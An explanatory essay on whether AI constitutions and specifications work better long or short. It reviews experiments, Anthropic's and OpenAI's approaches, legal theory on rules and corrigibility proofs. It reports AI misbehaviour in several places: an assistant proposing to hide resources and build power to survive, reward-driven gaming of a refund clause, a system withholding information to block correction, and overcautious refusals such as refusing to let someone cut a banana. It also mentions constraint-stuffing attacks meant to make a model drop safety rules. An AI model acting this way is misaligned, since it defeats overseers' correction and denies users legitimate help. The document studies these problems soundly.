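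Models may follow prohibitions more reliably than other rules when they have a lot to do at once. Kutomanov describes a 2026 experiment by Mittal in which models followed formatting instructions while working on a second task. Compliance fell most for requirements that applied to the end of the answer and hardly fell for prohibitions. But Vasileva also gave models contradictory constraints, and they did not always obey the prohibition. They usually obeyed a ban on digits when another rule called for numbers, but almost always broke a ban on a letter when a required word contained it. She warns that an attacker might fill a prompt with constraints to make the model drop a safety rule, though she did not test this.

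*SpecEval* examines constitutions more directly by extracting statements from a developer's published guidelines, generating prompts aimed at them and having AI models judge the answers. Its minimum standard is that a developer's model should consistently satisfy the developer's guidelines when another of the developer's models is the judge. A failure means the guidelines, the answers and the judge don't all agree. A pass is weaker evidence, since a model and a judge from the same company may misread a rule in the same way.

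AI judges can also greatly overestimate how often responses follow many rules at once. In a test by Harada and colleagues, GPT-4o judged that 65.7% of responses followed all ten instructions, but a program found that only 21.3% did. Constitutions contain many rules that no program can check, so human reviewers would have to mark a sample of the answers, one rule at a time. A developer could test whether the number of rules is a problem by checking whether the model follows the same rule less often in requests that involve five or six rules than in requests that involve only that one.

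## Do long constitutions work better than short ones?

To find out whether extra rules improve a model's behaviour, researchers have to compare how models behave under constitutions of different lengths, and a few have done so. Counting how many rules a model can follow at once isn't enough, because an assistant that breaks three of fifty good rules may still do less harm than one that follows a single vague rule.

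### "Do what's best for humanity"

Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made the first careful comparison in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), which tested whether one broad principle could replace a list of specific ones. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which one model writes two answers to each of many questions and a second model picks the better answer according to a principle from the constitution. A network called a preference model then learns from these choices to score answers.

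The specific constitution had four principles for each of five traits an assistant might express: a desire for power, a desire for self-preservation, a desire to copy itself, a taste for risk, and an insistence on having its own identity. The general constitution came in nine wordings, so it wasn't strictly a single principle. Under one wording, the better answer was the one that would appeal to someone who "deeply loves humanity". Others were about whether the AI put humanity's good above its own interests, which comes close to naming some of the traits.

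In the cleanest comparison, two preference models learned from the same questions and answers and differed only in the principles used to rate the answers. On some traits the general principles did nearly as well as the specific ones. They did worst on identity, where the model trained on them rated the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity. That seems right, since somebody could love humanity and still think an AI may have an identity of its own. Developers who want a particular answer to such a question need a principle that specifies it.

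The general principles also worked well only with a larger preference model, one with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the specific principles could already recognise the simpler traits, such as a desire for power. We can't infer much about current models from those sizes, but less capable models seem to need more detailed principles.

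Kundu and colleagues then trained whole assistants, including one that learned from the general principles and human ratings of helpfulness. People who chatted with this assistant found it almost as harmless as one trained on a conventional constitution, which targeted toxic, unethical and illegal content. It was also much less likely than the conventional assistant to express a desire for power. When asked what it would do if others wanted to take something essential to its survival, the conventional assistant suggested hiding it and building up its own power. The assistant trained on the general principles answered that it would not do anything deceptive or harmful just to survive.

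The short constitution's apparent advantage seems to reflect both the longer one's omission of power and a difference in the questions used to train the two assistants' preference models. The general model was trained on 97,706 questions about troubling traits, while the conventional one was trained on attempts to provoke harmful content. The questions therefore supplied some of the detail missing from the general principles.

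A third assistant learned from the general principles without any ratings of helpfulness, and after a while it became evasive. It recommended "trusted human experts" and asked whether it could help with another topic. Principles about avoiding harm to humanity do little to discourage unhelpful answers.

Kundu and colleagues concluded that general and specific principles are both useful, and that specific ones give finer control over particular harms. They also warned that a general principle leaves interpretation to the model, and that this interpretation probably varies with language and era. A model trained on a general principle may seem reliably harmless and then fail in ways nobody predicted.

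### Fifteen principles instead of 58

Removing overlap can also shorten a list. In *C3AI* (2025), Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues started with 58 principles from an earlier Anthropic constitution. They had a small model, Llama-3-8B, use each principle to choose between paired answers. If two principles nearly always led the model to the same choices, one was probably redundant. The researchers kept 15 that overlapped little and represented the main groups of principles.

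They then trained one copy of a model on the full list and another on the short list. The table compares both with the original model.

| Test | Before training | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attempts to bypass safety training | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Refusing to assist misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Excessive caution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
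| General knowledge | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The short list did about as well as the long one on most tests and clearly better on the first. However, each of the 11,230 training conversations used one principle picked at random, so neither model had to satisfy a whole list at once. Each principle on the long list was used in about 190 conversations, and each on the short list in about 750. The short list may have done well because its model got more training on each principle. Kyrychenko and colleagues also didn't train a model on 15 principles picked at random, so we can't tell how much their way of selecting principles contributed.

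Both lists did worse in the other test, in which Llama-3-8B compared the trained models' answers with the original model's, one principle at a time. If training had made no difference, the trained models would have won half the comparisons. They won 45.5% with the long list and 45.9% with the short one. With either list, they won about 63% of the comparisons on avoiding aggression but only about 25% on friendliness. This may be because training taught the models to refuse dangerous requests more often, and a refusal is neither aggressive nor friendly. Llama-3-8B is also a small model, so its judgments may be unreliable.

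Kyrychenko and colleagues think that models follow specific prohibitions more easily than broad positive principles. Yet the positive principles better predicted which answers people prefer. "Choose the response that provides the better answer" agreed with people's choices 68.5% of the time in conversations where the aim was to be helpful. A principle against giving financial advice agreed 51.3% of the time across all conversations, barely better than chance. This figure mostly reflects cases where the rule doesn't apply, since most conversations have nothing to do with money, so it doesn't make the rule a bad one.

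### Robots with reversed values

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the widest comparison of lengths in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), testing 339 constitutions for robots. People wrote some of these, including Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and a language model wrote others as rules to prevent accidents in homes and offices shown in pictures.

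The researchers put each constitution in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, described a situation, and asked whether an instruction would violate the constitution. One instruction was for a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. They then compared the model's answers with human judgments of whether the instruction was undesirable, which guessing would match about half the time.

The test had two versions. In the normal one, the model used its ordinary sense of good and bad. In the other, it was told in the prompt that this sense was reversed but that it must still follow its constitution strictly. The table shows how often the model agreed with people.

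| Constitution | Characters | Normal values | Reversed values | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 50.0 |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 20.0 |
| Nine principles from Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% | 16.6 |
| "Good person" text, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 27.5 |
| 128 rules based on science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% | 4.3 |
| 128 robot rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 6.8 |

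With normal values, length made little difference. The 929-character constitution did slightly better than one about 320 times as long, but with 1,140 human labels, the gap was only about a dozen answers. With reversed values, the longer constitution did better by almost 20 percentage points.

A short constitution, like the five-word request to the firefighter, leaves the reader to supply the rest. A model with reversed values therefore goes wrong if its only instruction is to act like a good person. A rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" doesn't depend on the model's values, because the model only has to know where the fence is. The last column of the table is a rough measure of how much each text leaves to the reader's values. (The first row exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Without a constitution, the researchers had to ask whether the instruction was undesirable, and reversed values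 affect the answer to that question more directly.)

A constitution's length is a poor predictor of how well it holds up when its values are reversed. Anthropic's nine principles scored 69.8% with reversed values, while a set of 128 robot rules 22 times as long scored 63.4%. The science-fiction rules were about a seventeenth as long as the longest text in the table but scored within two points of it. Length probably matters less than how many situations the rules settle without requiring the reader to judge what is good.

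Many added rules also repeat what a constitution already contains. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) describes the related project that produced the science-fiction rules. To build a constitution of 128 rules, the project's program went through candidates one at a time and kept about 6% of them. It rejected 1,446 because they overlapped with a rule already on the list and 579 because it found ethical problems in them. In the robot tests, however, the 128 filtered rules scored 74.5% on average across the two versions, while 128 rules picked at random scored 77.9%.

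In the reversed version of the test, the prompt ordered the model to obey its constitution, so the test shows only how much guidance a text gives an obedient model with bad judgment. A system working to evade its rules could ignore a long constitution as easily as a short one. Detail is therefore most useful for a system that tries to comply but would otherwise misjudge the case. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of small models that run quickly enough to control a robot but may not know enough about safety.

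Gemini 1.5 Pro is also an old model now, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on a newer one. A stronger model might need less guidance in the normal version. There is less reason to expect improvement in the reversed version, because a more capable model with bad values could apply them more consistently. The comparison also tested only rules in a prompt.

### When amendments help and when they hurt

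Sermanet and colleagues also tested constitutions that grow by amendment. A language model repeatedly invents a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, then rewrites the rule to handle it. For example, Asimov's First Law says a robot may not injure a human being, so a robot following it might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. An amendment lets the robot act if doing so minimises harm.

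| Constitution | Rounds of amendment | Normal values | Reversed values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's Three Laws | 0 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| | 5 | 83.3% | 53.4% | 68.3% |
| | 10 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 robot rules | 0 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| | 5 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| | 10 | 85.7% | 76.9% | 81.3% |
| 32 science-fiction rules | 2 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| | 5 | 84.8% | 71.3% | 78.1% |
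| | 10 | 87.5% | 72.8% | 80.1% |

Amendments made the Three Laws worse, mainly when the model's values were reversed. The surgery example suggests why. Whether an action injures somebody is mostly a question of fact, but whether it minimises harm is a question of judgment. Under the amended law, the model has to make that judgment, which a sensible model can use to save a patient but a model with reversed values can use to excuse an injury.

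The 32 robot rules improved in both versions. They began as short, narrow rules written for particular scenes, and such rules can forbid too much. During a live demonstration, a model with a different generated constitution refused to let someone cut a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. Amendments can relax rules like that. They also lengthened the 32 rules from about 3,000 characters to about 34,000 after five rounds, which gave the model more guidance when its own judgment was bad.

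More rounds of amendment don't reliably bring further gains. The science-fiction rules did better after two rounds than after five or ten, although the text after ten rounds was more than five times as long. Sermanet and colleagues noticed that heavily amended rules tend to become wordy and similar. An exception that fixes one rule may conflict with another, and they suggest that future methods take the whole constitution into account when amending it.

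### Why Anthropic prefers judgment

Anthropic used to train its Claude models on a list of separate principles, such as choosing the less racist or sexist answer (Fortune, 2026). In January 2026 it replaced the list with a constitution that explains why Anthropic wants Claude to behave in certain ways. The new constitution relies less on rules, but *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) puts it at more than 20,000 words. A long constitution therefore need not be a long list of rules, because much of it may explain how to weigh one consideration against another.

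The document itself sets out the case for both approaches. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, grant that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate. Rules also don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. But they can't anticipate every situation, and rigidly following one can defeat its purpose. Askell and colleagues therefore reserve firm rules mainly for three kinds of case:

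- Mistakes would be so costly that predictability matters most.
- The model's judgment may not be reliable enough.
- Without a firm commitment, people would have an incentive to manipulate the model.

The second condition matches the robot results, where specific rules helped most when the model's values were bad. Anthropic uses similar reasoning when it asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even if Claude's broader ethical views conflict with that. Imperfect training might have given the model harmful values without anyone noticing.

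Askell and colleagues also object that a model may learn more from narrow rules than its developers intended. Suppose developers train a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person. The model might conclude, "I am the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself" than about meeting people's needs. It could then carry that attitude into conversations about code or money, where the rule doesn't apply. If this happens often, each added rule brings a risk that nobody can find by reading the rule or checking it against the others.

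The constitution presents this as Anthropic's "present understanding", and the comparisons of length don't test it. Sermanet and colleagues put their rules in a prompt, which doesn't change what a model has learned. Kundu and colleagues did find that training on a few principles changed behaviour the principles didn't mention, though in a helpful direction. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a method suited to the question. It trains a separate version of a model on each of 66 values, such as engaging with people without condescension, using 5,000 conversations that illustrate that value. Researchers could check whether each version also behaves differently on the other 65.

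### Why OpenAI spells things out

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit policies. In its March 2026 account, OpenAI considers whether a capable model could work out the right behaviour from the goal "be helpful and safe". It accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where there is a right answer. But people disagree about what is helpful or safe, and greater intelligence doesn't settle which trade-off to make. A model with only the short goal would have to choose for itself which content to refuse, and the public would have no written policy to debate.

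OpenAI also writes detailed policies for practical reasons. They give its staff a common reference, help outsiders tell faults from intended behaviour, and give evaluators a list of things to test. They also help because a model rarely has information about who the user is or what they will do with an answer.

Some rules only make up for a model's weaknesses, and OpenAI expects to need fewer of these. It once advised models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, but newer models learn to do this in training without the rule. This agrees with what Kundu and colleagues found about small models. OpenAI still thinks clear rules become more important overall as models become more capable and act more independently, because a misunderstanding can then do more damage. The edition that Xie and colleagues audited five months later still had 405 rules.

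The two companies also write for different readers. Anthropic addresses its constitution mainly to Claude, so explaining the reasons is part of the training. OpenAI writes mainly for people who want to know how its models should behave and who need to be able to identify a violation. In earlier work at Anthropic, Kundu and colleagues trained a model to favour whatever was best for humanity. OpenAI, by contrast, says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that it doesn't want its models to pursue it on their own. It argues that if they did, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them.

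The approaches overlap in practice. Anthropic keeps some absolute prohibitions, while OpenAI has relatively few absolute rules and many defaults that users can change. OpenAI also lists considerations for the model to weigh in unclear cases. It expects trust in more independent systems to depend increasingly on their dispositions, such as a tendency to avoid unpleasant surprises.

### What critics object to

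The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thinks a purely rule-based approach will fail once models become capable enough. OpenAI asks models to follow the spirit of its rules as well as the letter, and he agrees that the system needs this to work well. But a very capable model might reason from the spirit of a rule to a conclusion its authors would reject. He compares this to Asimov's stories, in which robots reason from their laws to the good of humanity as a whole. A long list of rules read this way could turn back into a single general principle. None of the experiments above tests this prediction about future systems.

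Anthropic concedes that relying on judgment makes a model harder to predict and evaluate, and critics of its approach can start there. If Claude gives a surprising answer, an outsider may be unable to tell whether it broke the constitution or weighed the considerations differently. The legal scholar Yuval Shany is more favourable. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, he observes that many parts offer broad principles instead of clear rules, but that the definitions, examples and ranked priorities still give concrete guidance. He thinks the document improves transparency but wishes it went further.

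Developers could also add detail through examples, much as courts do through cases. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, who work out what a rule means by applying it to one case after another, with each decision guiding later ones. The Model Spec already includes some worked examples, usually pairing a good answer with a bad one, and OpenAI chooses hard cases close to the line between them. Such examples make a constitution longer without adding more general commands. For the emotional conversations that worry Anthropic, developers could show one person who needs a therapist and another who only wants to talk about a bad day.

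## How can one judge whether another part is worth adding?

Designers usually change a specification one part at a time, by adding an example, a rule or a reward term, so they can compare the specification with and without the new part. The part is worth adding if it prevents more expected loss than it causes. It can cause loss by being wrong, clashing with other parts, or taking up reviewers' time.

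### The marginal test

Suppose bereaved passengers make 2% of the airline's refund requests, and its refund assistant decides 30% of these wrongly, usually by charging a cancellation fee that the airline would rather waive. The airline considers adding a clause that waives the fee when a close relative has died. In tests, the clause cuts the error rate in these cases to 10%, which prevents 0.40 errors per 100 requests overall.

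The clause also leads the assistant to waive the fee wrongly in 0.1% of the other requests, when someone merely mentions a funeral. It conflicts with three existing clauses, on non-refundable fares, group bookings and late claims. Each conflict arises in 0.05% of requests, and the assistant resolves half of these cases wrongly. With these errors subtracted, the clause still prevents 0.227 errors per 100 requests.

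Now suppose the airline trains the assistant on customer ratings. Customers like having fees waived, so the assistant learns to treat requests as bereavement cases whenever it can, and misfires rise to 0.5% of the other requests.

| Errors per 100 requests | Ordinary use | Assistant steers towards misfires |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented in bereavement cases | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Added by misfires | 0.098 | 0.490 |
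| Added by clashes | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Net change | 0.227 fewer | 0.165 more |

The same clause now does more harm than good. Its benefit and harm are equal when it misfires on about 0.33% of the other requests. Its value also depends on the rest of the document. At the original misfire rate, the new clause could clash in this way with up to twelve other clauses and still be worth adding, but a thirteenth clash would make it do more harm than good.

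Errors differ in cost, and somebody has to pay for the review. In general, a part is worth adding if

$$q\,(e_0 - e_1)\,L_1 \;>\; (1-q)\,m\,L_2 \;+\; \sum_j k_j w_j L_3 \;+\; \frac{R}{N}$$

Here $q$ is the share of cases the part is meant for, and $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the error rates in those cases before and after adding it. The rate at which the part misfires in all other cases is $m$. The part clashes with part $j$ in a share $k_j$ of cases, and each clash causes an error with probability $w_j$. The three $L$s are the losses from each kind of error, and $R$ is the cost of review, spread over $N$ cases.

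If every error costs the airline $100 and the review costs $5,000, the clause saves enough to cover the review after about 22,000 requests in ordinary use. If charging a mourner instead costs $300 in lost goodwill and every other error still costs $100, the clause becomes worth having even when the assistant steers towards misfires. For every 100 requests, it then saves $120 and costs $56.50, before the cost of review.

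Designers rarely know all these numbers, but rough guesses can show which one the answer depends on. In this case, it is the misfire rate under training, which testing the clause's wording would not measure.

### Deciding in advance or case by case

Lawmakers face a similar choice about how much to settle in advance. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, which get their content only when someone later judges a case. A 50-mile-an-hour limit is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard.

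A rule costs more to write, but a standard costs more to apply, because each person has to work out what it requires. If a rule costs $F$ to write, and applying it costs $r$ per case where the standard would cost $s$, the rule is cheaper when

$$F < N(s - r)$$

Suppose a government spends $100,000 working out which solvents are safe to pour down a drain. The expense is justified if it saves 1,000 factories $500 each, but not if there are only three factories. Writing detail in advance is therefore worthwhile when similar cases are frequent.

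This reasoning favours long specifications for widely used AI systems. If an assistant has 100 million conversations a day, a situation that arises once in a million conversations comes up 100 times a day. Wide use spreads the effort of writing and reviewing a clause over more cases, but it doesn't lower the rate at which the clause misfires. A clause that causes more errors than it prevents is therefore not worth adding, however often it applies. The cases also have to be similar enough for one clause to cover them. Ten thousand unusual situations that each need their own clause may be common as a group, even though each is too rare to make its clause worthwhile.

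In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) separates how detailed a law is from when someone supplies the detail. A court can apply "reasonable speed" crudely, or it can consider the rain, the traffic and the state of the tyres. Likewise, an assistant may draw very fine distinctions when it applies a short instruction. Drafters must often choose between supplying the detail themselves and leaving the model to supply it later. The model will have more information about the case, but a vague standard gives it more room to favour whatever earns reward. An assistant that seeks high ratings can stretch "reasonable refund" further than "refund within 14 days".

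Kaplow's 1995 model of how complex laws should be takes into account the effort of learning them. A more detailed rule improves behaviour only among people who learn it, and some won't. Developers face the same problem when a model overlooks instructions in a long prompt.

### Accurate terms that still do harm

Adding an accurate part to a goal specification can make it worse. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* takes an example from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which a school can easily measure test scores but not creative problem-solving. If it pays teachers for test scores, they spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. The school may do better by paying a fixed salary, even though the scores are accurate. Similarly, a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to mislead customers about what needs repairing.

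Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car. Speed is easy to reward, while making room for other drivers is hard to measure. They suggest that designers may need to weaken the reward for speed, or sometimes leave out an easily measured outcome altogether.

The advice carries over to AI only in part. A teacher on a fixed salary still teaches, because she cares about her pupils or wants to keep her job. A system that only maximises reward has no such motives, so it has no reason to arrive once the reward for speed is removed. If the reward has only two terms, halving the weight on speed also changes behaviour in the same way as doubling the weight on courtesy, and it strengthens any incentive to fake courtesy just as much. A chatbot is more like the teacher, because it begins with habits learned from human writing, and a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour helps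 preserve them. Its developers might do better to rely on its existing habit of citing sources than to reward the number of sources an answer cites.

Whether a clause is needed also depends on what the reader would do without it. In another example from *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in its path. The robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't mention vases. A human worker paid by the box would walk around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she would feel that breaking one was wrong, and she knows that a court or an employer would see it the same way. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms.

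A clause about vases would add almost nothing for the worker, and for the robot it would solve the problem for only one object out of thousands. A general clause telling the robot to disturb as little as possible covers more objects but fails in other ways. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, nobody minds a broken vase, unless the patients believe that the vase is sacred and that breaking it will anger the gods.

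Some contracts are incomplete because the parties expect to renegotiate once they know more. Designers can likewise release a short specification and add to it as cases arise. This works as long as the system accepts the changes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a more strategic system might withhold information to keep its designers from changing the original reward. Designers who doubt they can revise a specification later have more reason to write the detail before release.

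### When a near miss is worse

The marginal test can give the wrong answer if it leaves out a rare but terrible outcome. The Arbital article *Separation from hyperexistential risk* argues that designers should keep an AI system far from any design whose results would be worse than human extinction. If a system's goal contained a complete and accurate account of human values, one reversed sign would make it pursue whatever people would most hate. A system told to make paperclips could also kill everyone, but reversing its sign would only make it avoid paperclips. By this argument, added detail about human values can make success more likely but also make the worst failure much worse.

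The GPT-2 model that learned from a reversed reward is a mild example, because the raters' instructions had identified the worst text so clearly.

Count success as 1, extinction as 0 and a reversal, which is worse than extinction, as $-H$. Suppose more detail raises the chance of success by five percentage points but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a reversal. The detail is worth adding only if $0.05 > 0.0001H$, so $H$ must be below 500. People who think some outcomes are thousands of times as bad as extinction would reject the detail, and others would accept it.

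Several objections weaken the argument. Most errors in a long specification omit or misweight something rather than reverse the whole specification. A complete reversal is also easy to notice in a weak system, as it was with GPT-2, although a powerful system might not leave people time to respond. And a short specification doesn't keep human values out of a modern system, because a chatbot with a one-sentence constitution may still learn from a reward model that represents in detail what people like and dislike. Reversing the sign of that model's reward would do the same damage. The argument therefore seems strongest for systems with a limited task, whose designers can leave most human values out of both the instructions and the training signal.

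### One goal or a few

Some researchers try to avoid both long specifications and goals that are almost right but have terrible results by choosing a goal that makes mistakes correctable. In 2024 Max Harms proposed giving an AI system corrigibility as its only goal, so that no other value could compete with it. He hoped that a nearly corrigible system would help its makers fix their mistakes, though he later criticised the proposal. Even this single goal has several parts, because somebody must decide who may correct the system and what counts as manipulating those people. Soares and colleagues needed five requirements for a shutdown button alone.

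Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, offers a mathematical reason to keep the number of goals small. He models alignment as a conversation among $N$ people and AI systems about $M$ objectives. Each objective scores every possible state of the world from 0 to 1. The participants exchange messages until, with high probability, no two of them differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in the score they expect on any objective. Nayebi proves that in some cases every possible method needs at least on the order of

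$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits of communication, even if all the participants are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

Under this bound, 405 objectives need 81 times as much communication as five. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only as much communication as doubling the number of objectives. Nayebi also gives a method that always reaches agreement, but part of the communication it needs grows with $M^3$. As with the product rule for long specifications, keeping the overall risk of failure at $\delta$ requires each objective to fail with a probability of at most $\delta/M$, and this takes more messages.

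Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. His bound supports this only if there are enormously many of them, because the communication required rises in proportion to the number of objectives, $M$. The bound also describes the worst case, and agreeing on objectives that resemble one another may take much less communication. A language model has read trillions of words, many of them about what people want, so it may have acquired much of this information with little extra communication. And the theorem is about how much communication is needed, so it doesn't show that a system with more objectives fails more often.

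### Five ranked values

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes five values for an assistant with an off switch. In the simplest version, the assistant chooses once whether to act immediately (which disables the switch), wait for a person to approve the action, or shut itself down. The weights in the table are an invented example.

| Value | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
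| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting or shutting down | 34 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the switch still works as before, down to −1 | 23 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 22 |
| Low impact | 0 if other options stay open, down to −1 | 21 |
| The task | Between $-B$ and $B$ | 1 |

The assistant maximises the weighted sum. The weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ must fall in order and satisfy

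$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5$$

where $c$ is the smallest penalty for impact that the assistant can incur. The weights in the table meet these conditions if $B = 1$ and $c = 0.1$. Acting without approval then loses 68 points for deference. The most it could gain is 44 for truthfulness, 21 for low impact and 2 for the task, which adds up to 67. Since no combination of gains is large enough, the best policy always waits. Similar arguments show that it tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum.

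The result is partly built in, because the highest weight rewards waiting directly, but the proof also shows how large the gaps between the weights have to be. Those gaps work only because Nayebi's scheme limits the task reward to $B$, so even winning a lottery can't push it higher. In the scheme that Soares and colleagues tested, a lottery win could make a fixed reward for shutdown too small.

A corrigible assistant can still do harm. Nayebi gives a case in which acting is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the person approves everything. The assistant waits for approval, gets it and acts, which is worse than shutting down. To show that people benefit on average, he has to assume that they switch the assistant off whenever they should expect acting to be worse than stopping, and that stopping immediately does no harm on average.

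The theorem also allows for mistakes in the learned scores. With the weights above, the chance of a violation is at most about 11% if the assistant plans perfectly and its total score is never wrong by more than 0.0025. Making the top four weights ten times larger lowers that maximum to about 0.1%, or to about 1% if the errors also grow tenfold. The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation, which designers can seldom guarantee.

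The guarantee becomes much weaker over many rounds, because a later reward might make up for a violation now. Nayebi's proof therefore needs the assistant to care very little about the future. He puts the highest workable discount factor at one third in the most favourable case, whereas reinforcement learning often uses 0.99. The true limit seems to be lower still. The safety margin for low impact is smaller than $\alpha_4$, yet it has to exceed

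$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4) \;>\; \frac{8\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha_4$$

which is possible only if $\gamma$ is below one ninth. Above the limit, Nayebi recommends clipping, which restricts how large later rewards can be. The limit on the chance of a violation also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With a discount factor of one third, ten rounds multiply it by 29,524, so the learned scores would have to be extraordinarily accurate.

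Five values may also contain many more than five parts. For example, the assistant measures its impact by averaging the changes in a list of things worth preserving, such as the power supply. If the list has 50 items, losing one completely changes the average by only 0.02. The smallest penalty $c$ is therefore at most 0.02, so when $B = 1$, the weight on low impact must be over 100 times the weight on the task. Each item that designers add to the list makes the others count for less, unless they also widen the gap between the two weights.

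*Absolutist AI* (2023) raises the related problem that an AI system given strict duties will have a motive to look for loopholes, so designers still have to state the duties precisely and train the system to follow them properly. Nayebi's design has the advantage of fewer duties and a clear order among them, but "truthful" and "low impact" remain hard to define.

### A procedure for adding and removing parts

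Before adding a part, designers should show that the simpler version fails. For the bereavement clause, they would look for requests that the assistant gets wrong without it and run each one several times. If they can't find any, the assistant probably already infers what the clause would say. If they do find a failure, it also helps them see whether editing the specification could fix the cause. When a failure would be too disastrous to wait for, they have to rely on a simulation or a precise description of how it would happen.

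They should then test the new part on cases it isn't meant for. Testing about 60 bereavement requests with the clause and 60 without it will usually reveal a fall in errors from 30% to 10%. But if the clause misfires on 0.1% of other requests, testers need to try about 3,000 of those to have a 95% chance of seeing even one misfire. Testers who look only at the cases that prompted the clause will therefore miss most of the harm it does. If the system will train on the new specification, they also need to repeat the test after training, because the system may have learned to exploit the clause.

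Conflicts are easier to check for before a part is added. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for self-driving cars that translates each proposed rule into formal logic. It then checks that the rule refers to things that exist in the system, doesn't contradict the existing rules, and preserves required safety properties. The system adds only rules that pass every check. Most rules in a constitution are too vague to check this way, so their drafters have to look for a concrete case in which two rules conflict.

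Where two parts may conflict, drafters should state which one gives way, as OpenAI does with its levels of authority. If the airline says that the bereavement clause overrides the three it clashes with, and that order is right, the clause prevents a net 0.302 errors per 100 requests instead of 0.227. When the parts are reward terms, the weights must also preserve the ranking when the stakes are highest, as the limit $B$ ensures in Nayebi's design.

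Designers should remove parts one at a time and retest, especially after switching to a more capable model. The best tests are the failures that justified each part, because a rule that matters in one request out of a thousand will look useless in a small random sample.

However, removing one part at a time can mislead when two rules back each other up. Taking out either one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, and a designer who deletes both loses the protection. Rehan and colleagues therefore also test combinations. Twenty rules have more than a million subsets, so their method saves earlier results and skips any set that contains a smaller one it has already identified. In their tests, a language model judged whether the driving goal was still achievable without the missing conditions. This is quicker than running the car, but it depends on the model's understanding of driving.

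The method also merges overlapping conditions before testing them. In one example, "Driver maintains control of the vehicle" and "Driver is aware of surrounding traffic" become a single condition joined by "and". This makes the list one item shorter, but the driver still has to do both things, and a test that removes the merged condition can't show which of them mattered.
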